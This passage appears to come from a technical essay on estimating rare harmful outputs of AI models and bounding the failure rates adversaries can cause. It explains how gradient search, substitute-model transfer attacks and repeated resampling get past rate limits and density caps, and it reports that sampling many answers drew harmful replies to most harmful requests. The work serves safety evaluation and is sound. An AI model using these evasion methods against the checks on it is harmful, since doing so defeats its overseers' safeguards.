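They still want alternatives to importance sampling, because it can fail when inputs that cause the event are hard to find. Their example is a model that outputs a 256-bit cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2^−256. But an independence assumption may be wrong. In an illustration by the Alignment Research Center, a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, each with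 probability 1/100. Assuming the features are independent gives an estimate of 10^−40, but if a single cause switched on all 20, the true probability would be 1/100.

Wu and Hilton connect these estimates to worst-case performance in two ways. First, an event too rare to appear in training can become much more common when the inputs change, especially if an adversary chooses them. Second, a developer who can estimate the probability of a bad output can train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because the method finds bad inputs for the developer to train on. With activation extrapolation, it might also reduce failures that nobody has found. For an α-smooth adversary, halving the true ε halves the bound ε/α, but lowering only the estimate leaves the bound unchanged.

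The experiments are far from a realistic specification. A developer worried about a single token could block it, and Wu and Hilton say that worrying behaviours probably involve long chains of text or actions. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found further problems when they retested the methods on the same models and distributions. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had also adjusted all the methods' outputs before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

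Parulekar and Liu also tried *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into more common stages. If one in ten of the activations that reach each of six stages gets past it, the estimate is 10^−6. This method usually did better than activation extrapolation when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate. The second kind of scoring suits a specification, since an underestimate of ε makes the guarantee false. Unlike 3/N, however, an estimate that tends to be too high is not an upper bound with known confidence.

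More recent work applies importance sampling to whole answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. They alter the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model, and reweight them. Their estimates agreed with brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of about 10^−4. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, but repeatedly shift the sampling towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event.

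### Forecasting the worst requests

An adversary cares less about the average request than about the requests most likely to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how bad the worst request will be in a much larger deployment. It defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds.

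A smoothed adversary with α = 1/n can cause a failure rate of at least Q(n), because it can spread its probability over the worst 1/n of requests, each of which fails with probability at least Q(n).

The forecast assumes that −log Q(n) falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the threshold is 10^−6 for the worst hundredth of requests and 10^−4 for the worst thousandth. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, so the next two should be about 2.7 and 1.8. These give thresholds of 0.002 for the worst ten-thousandth and 0.017 for the worst hundred-thousandth. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

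The forecasting method was tested on Claude models from 2024, with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 requests, based on 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. About a third of all forecasts of the worst request were too low. The method assumes that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and adversaries who adapt to the model are left for future work.

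### Who enforces the limit on the adversary

A measured ε is of little use without a reason to believe the assumed α, and physical noise can supply that reason. An attacker can place a misleading object in front of a camera but cannot cancel the sensor's next random error, because the attacker does not know what it will be. α shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates, so such noise may give a useful α for a system that reads only a few numbers, but not for a camera with a million pixels.

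The attacker can also choose objects that work despite the noise. Dreossi and colleagues describe a method by Anish Athalye and others that searches for images that fool a classifier on average over a distribution of transformations. Such images are consistent with the bound ε/α, which already allows for the most damaging place to put the noise. But a developer cannot argue that noise will spoil every carefully designed attack.

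A digital interface that accepts exact inputs imposes no cap, because a user can submit one chosen file with probability 1, however improbable it was under μ. For text, it is unclear what counts as small noise. Deleting one letter can change a dose from 5 mg to 5 g, while rewriting a whole sentence can leave its meaning unchanged. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so inputs with the same meaning can carry very different risks.

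The system could reword each request at random before answering it, but this would not give a useful α either. Suppose it picks evenly among 1,000 versions of a request, each with probability 10^−30 under μ. Each version then has probability 10^−3, so its density relative to μ is 10^27. To meet a density cap of 1,000, the 1,000 versions would have to make up at least a thousandth of all requests under μ. Randomness inside the system can support other guarantees, such as those from randomized smoothing.

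Software can enforce the cap by restricting what users may choose. A driving simulator could draw 1,000 scenarios from μ and let the user pick one, which guarantees α = 0.001 whatever the user knows. This would suit few products, because people want to write their own requests.

### Why search can exceed the cap

A rate limit seems a more practical way to justify α. An attacker who draws n inputs from μ and keeps the most harmful one is α-smooth with α = 1/n, so a limit of 1,000 trials would give α = 0.001. The argument fails if the attacker uses the results of earlier trials to design the next one.

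Gradients make this kind of search efficient. An attacker who may add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible additions. A gradient indicates which replacements are likely to help, so a search of a few thousand steps can find an addition that random draws would almost never produce. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods also use gradients, and with 65,536 runs of the model could find inputs that cause events too rare to show up in as many random draws.

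Dreossi and colleagues describe attackers who, without access to a model's internals, train a substitute on its responses, search the substitute for failures, and use those failures against the original. Limiting requests to the original does not limit searches of the substitute. A capable AI agent could also read published attacks, work out why they succeed, and write a new one that might succeed on its first submission.

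Rate limits are more useful for limiting the share of a system's traffic that comes from attackers. If attackers send at most a share s of the requests and everyone else's requests follow μ, the overall failure rate is at most ε + s. With ε = 10^−6 and attackers sending one request in 10,000, the bound is about one failure in 10,000 requests, even if every attack succeeds. This protects the average user, but it is not enough when a single successful attack would be a disaster.

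### Repeated attempts

Even if the cap holds, it applies to one attempt at a time. If each attempt fails with probability at most p, the probability of at least one failure in n attempts is at most

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 10^−3 and n = 1,000, this is 63 per cent. Independent attempts that each fail with probability exactly p reach this value. An adaptive adversary cannot exceed it if every attempt fails with probability at most p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 attempts below one in a thousand requires p of about 10^−6. With α = 10^−3, that means ε = 10^−9 and about three billion tests without a failure.

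A system that samples its answers at random may fail when someone repeats a request without changing it. Angell and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests, none of which included a jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0 per cent of the requests received at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models they tested, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

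No single request has to be especially dangerous for the total risk to be high. Jones and colleagues calculate the *aggregate risk* of n requests with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, p_n as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_n).

A million requests with a probability of 10^−6 each give the same 63 per cent.

The best response is to limit the number of attempts. Ten attempts at p = 10^−3 carry a total risk of about 1 per cent, but an attacker with 100 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts. The system can also return the same answer to identical requests, which makes exact repetition useless, but a slightly altered request still counts as a new attempt. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment as a warning of how close the model is to the unwanted behaviour. If the warning comes early enough, the developer could stop the system before a failure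 occurs.

### Sequences of decisions

Many AI systems act in several steps, such as searching for files, editing them and sending the result. The relative density of a whole sequence is the product of the densities at each step, so a cap of 2 per step allows a relative density of about a million over 20 steps, as with the quantilizer that made 20 trades. If a failure depends on a combination of individually harmless steps, guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 10^−3 would take about three billion tests without a failure, each covering all 20 steps.

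A cap on the whole sequence avoids this growth. To keep the product below 1,000 over 20 steps, the developer could allow a factor of 1.41 at each step, since 1.41^20 is about 1,000. A running budget is more flexible:

1. Start with a budget of 1,000.
2. At each step, choose actions from any distribution whose density relative to the base distribution is at most the remaining budget.
3. Divide the budget by the relative density of the action actually taken.
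4. When the budget reaches 1, follow the base distribution exactly for all the remaining steps.

The relative density of the whole sequence cannot exceed 1,000. A system that doubled the probability of its chosen action at every step would reach this cap in about ten steps, and would then have to sample its actions from the base distribution. A developer who can score complete plans in advance can stay within the same cap by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution and choosing the best.

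Such a budget suits limits on the system's own actions, as in a quantilizer. A language model can calculate the probability of each token it writes under both its current settings and a reference version, so its software can track how much of the budget has been used. When the adversary is a person typing requests, the software has no access to the distribution the requests came from, so it can't calculate how much of the budget they use.
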